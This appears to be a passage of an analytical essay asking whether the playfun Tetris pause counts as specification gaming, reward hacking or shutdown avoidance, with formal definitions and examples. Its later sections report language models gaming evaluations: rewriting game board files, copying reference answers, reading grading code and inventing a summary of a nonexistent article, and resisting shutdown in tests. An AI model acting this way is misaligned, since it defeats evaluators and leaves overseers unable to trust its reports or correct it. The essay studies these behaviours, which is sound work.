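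However, Krakovna's list excludes behaviour that is merely suboptimal, and the stacking may be no more than that. Completing a line takes several well-placed pieces, and playfun searched only seconds ahead and largely at random, so it may never have found a line. Murphy's remark that the placement was "worse than random" is some evidence that the objective favoured bad placements, because a search that is merely weak should do about as well as chance. But he gave no figures and reported no random run for comparison. Someone could test this by removing the score and piece counts from the objective, leaving the search unchanged, and checking whether the stacking changed.

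The label "specification gaming" fits the whole run better than it fits either the pause, which is the more obvious trick, or the stacking, which is the more obvious failure. Over the run, the program apparently kept making progress by its own measure without ever clearing a line. The fit is still loose, but Krakovna herself called the category "somewhat vague".

The same search also exploited a bug in Super Mario Bros., the kind of trick that Murphy listed among the program's delights. Mario bounced off one enemy into the feet of another. The game counts any contact with an enemy as a stomp while Mario is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him, so he survived and bounced up to a platform he would otherwise have missed. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. Their example of a welcome surprise is Move 37,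 the strange but pivotal move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the example in the right category, but its explanation is doubtful. It describes models "trained to play Tetris" that pause because "there's no negative feedback if you never actually lose". Murphy's program had no such training, and playfun never gives a move a negative score.

### Reward hacking

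In a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, the Berkeley researcher Cassidy Laidlaw said of reward hacking that "you kind of know it when you see it". Everyday definitions are not much stricter. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines it as learning an "unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly" but isn't what people intended. Apart from the word "learning", this is close to the definition of specification gaming, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

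The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare a proxy reward, which the system optimizes, with the true reward, which people care about. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. With J₁ for the proxy and J₂ for the true reward, the pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

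J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Suppose a person wants three rooms cleaned and values each at 1, but rewards a robot only for the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1.

Strictly speaking, "hackable" describes a pair of rewards, not a behaviour. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every possible policy is allowed, including ones that act partly at random, any two rewards are hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies identically. Calling Murphy's objective hackable therefore adds almost no information. It is more useful to check whether the proxy and the true goal rank two particular ways of playing differently.

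The table compares staying paused just before the last piece with playing it, and stacking pieces hurriedly with packing them into rows. It assumes that pausing and hurried stacking each scored higher on the program's objective within the few seconds it could look ahead, which is likely for the pause and less certain for the stacking.

| If the true goal is | Is pausing a hack? | Is stacking a hack? |
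|---|---|---|
| Points | No, the score is the same either way | Yes over a whole game, but perhaps not over the next few seconds |
| Lines cleared | No, there are none either way | Yes |
| Humanlike play | Yes, a person would finish the game | Yes |

The famous part of the story thus counts as reward hacking only if Murphy wanted the program to play like a person. That is the least likely of the three goals, because he wanted to automate the games and welcomed moves that no human would make.

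The stacking column also has a weakness. Over a whole game, packing the pieces well would probably have raised the score and the piece counts more than building a stack that soon reached the top. Judged over that longer period, stacking does worse even on the proxy, so it is just short-sighted.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, thought the earlier definition too demanding about what makes a proxy safe. Theirs has two parts, both tied to a "base policy", an ordinary way of doing the task:

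1. The proxy must be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the true reward R in the situations and actions that the base policy produces.
2. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does: J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

In their traffic simulation, the true goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds mean shorter commutes. But self-driving cars optimized for average speed blocked the on-ramps to keep the highway clear, and the true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

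Murphy's own play is the natural base policy for Tetris, because learnfun derived the objective from it. If the goal is to clear lines and he cleared even one in his recording, the program did worse than he did, and the run as a whole counts as reward hacking. The pause alone doesn't count, because Murphy would have lost from the same position with the same score and no more lines. If the goal is humanlike play, the base policy is perfect by definition and any departure from it counts as reward hacking, which makes the test nearly useless. If the base policy is random play instead, the program probably did no worse on lines, because random play rarely completes one.

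Under this definition, failures caused by a weak search can also count as faults in the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues partly address this by calling a proxy hackable only if an optimal policy for it does worse than the base policy. A far stronger planner with Murphy's objective would probably have cleared lines, since the score stops rising when play stops. So the run may count as reward hacking even though the objective was not hackable in this sense.

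Their proposed remedy also fits the Tetris case well. They found that keeping a system's actions close to those of the base policy is often not enough. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step still took glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unfamiliar situations worked better. playfun had only the weaker kind of protection. Its motifs came from Murphy's recording, but nothing discouraged it from using Start in a situation he hadn't recorded, or from leaving the game paused.

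None of this mathematics requires training. Any procedure for choosing moves can count as a policy, and Murphy's objective function can stand in for the proxy reward. But the name "reward hacking" does suggest training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026), a LessWrong post, separates two uses of the term. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In "task gaming", a model cheats at a task described to it in words. playfun fits neither, because it had no reward-based training at Tetris and nobody described the game to it.

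In practice, the term is used more loosely. METR, an organization that tests AI models, uses "reward hacking" for any cheating on its tasks, even though the models get no reward for their scores, according to a footnote quoted in the comments on that post. By that standard the term is mostly acceptable here, but it is still the worse choice because it encourages a mistake common in the retellings, that the program learned to pause. Whether a program learned its behavior also matters for fixing it. A trained model may repeat bad behavior on new tasks even after someone corrects the reward, whereas a corrected objective would affect playfun's next choice of ten frames.

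### Shutdown avoidance

Shutdown avoidance means acting to prevent oneself from being switched off or interrupted. The Tetris pause held off a game over, which would have ended the game but not the program. Murphy saw the program keep playing after a game over in a long Super Mario Bros. run. Mario ran out of time, lost all his lives, started again and got back to the same spot.

The program also had no information about being switched off, since the game's memory contains nothing about playfun or Murphy. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on designing AI systems that let people shut them down, says that a system that plans for its goals will by default resist being switched off if it understands the world well enough to know that this would stop it from achieving them. playfun didn't come close to meeting this condition.

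In Bubble Bobble, pausing let the program wait while its search continued. Murphy suggested letting the program skip a turn, which would have served the same purpose without the Start button. Pausing also brought the real shutdown closer, because Murphy stopped that run partly because it was "getting pretty pausey".

The pause does, however, fit a well-known argument about self-preservation. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play while it is off, then it should try to stay on. Staying on is instrumental, meaning that it is useful for the goal and not a goal in itself. The argument requires only a state that blocks further gains and an action that keeps the machine out of that state. The machine need not fear death or wish to live. The explanation of the Tetris pause is almost the same, with "game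 over" in place of "off".

*Instrumental convergence*, an article on the same idea, uses plane tickets to show why no special drive is necessary. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they have an independent urge to buy tickets. Similarly, playfun could avoid a game over without any part of it valuing survival.

This also explains why the program sacrificed lives in Bubble Bobble. Those deaths are evidence against a built-in urge to survive, but they fit the instrumental argument, which predicts that a system will avoid a loss only when the loss lowers its own measure of success. Similarly, once the remaining dots in Pac-Man were too far away for any of the simulated futures to reach, Pac-Man ran into the ghosts and died with 13 dots left.

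Some sceptics reject the worry about self-preservation by denying that AI systems will have the instinct. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, for example, argues that we shouldn't expect such instincts unless AI systems evolve through blind natural selection. That may be right about instincts, but it doesn't address Omohundro's argument, because playfun paused without having any instincts.

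The parallel is limited because looking further ahead affects the two cases differently. Murphy noted that when Mario dies, little changes in memory until he reappears at a checkpoint, so the program can't properly avoid death unless its simulated futures run past that moment. If they ran much further, playfun's simulations of Tetris might have reached a new game after the lost one, in which the score could rise again. For Omohundro's chess machine, looking further ahead makes being switched off look worse, because it plays no more chess at all.

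"Shutdown avoidance" is therefore the wrong name for what happened. The pause can still help explain why a more capable system might resist shutdown without wanting to live, as long as anyone retelling it makes clear that nobody was trying to shut down Murphy's program. Some language models do resist shutdown in tests, and *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traces one reported case to a misguided effort to finish the assigned task.

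### Language models that reason about the test

The closest modern parallel comes from the tic-tac-toe experiments in *Winning at All Cost* (2025), in which language models played against a program built to play perfectly and could also edit the game's files. When the prompt told them not to lose, they frequently left the game instead of making a move that might lead to a loss. Later writers added this instruction to Murphy's story, but here the models were actually given it, and quitting is a loophole in it. Across the experiments, though, the most common trick was to rewrite the file that stored the board, for instance so that the model was one move from winning.

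According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025), this is part of a wider change. Older systems usually found their hacks through random exploration, whereas recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them and then exploit what they find. In one METR test, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Its code copied the answer from the reference solution, and a comment in the code described this as a "cheating route".

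playfun's pause belongs with the older kind. The program applied its scoring rule to each simulated future, but it had no way to consider the rule itself, or to notice that the rule and the game of Tetris had come apart.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often language models do this in eight settings. In one, a model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

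Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. Each model gamed its tasks more often after the training, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was larger in coding settings (301%) than elsewhere (43%). After the training, their output also mentioned weaknesses in the grading more often, though the researchers could not tell whether the models reasoned about these weaknesses more or only put more of their reasoning into words. Letting a model give up on an impossible task reduced the gaming substantially but didn't end it. playfun never had that option, since it always had to choose another ten frames.

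These results are evidence about the effects of training, which the Tetris run can't provide. But the aim of Murphy's program is easier to determine. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* criticizes the assumption that reinforcement learning, by definition, produces a system that aims at reward. Researchers have to investigate what a trained model is aiming at, but they can read playfun's aim in its source code, where Murphy programmed it to pick the candidate with the highest score.
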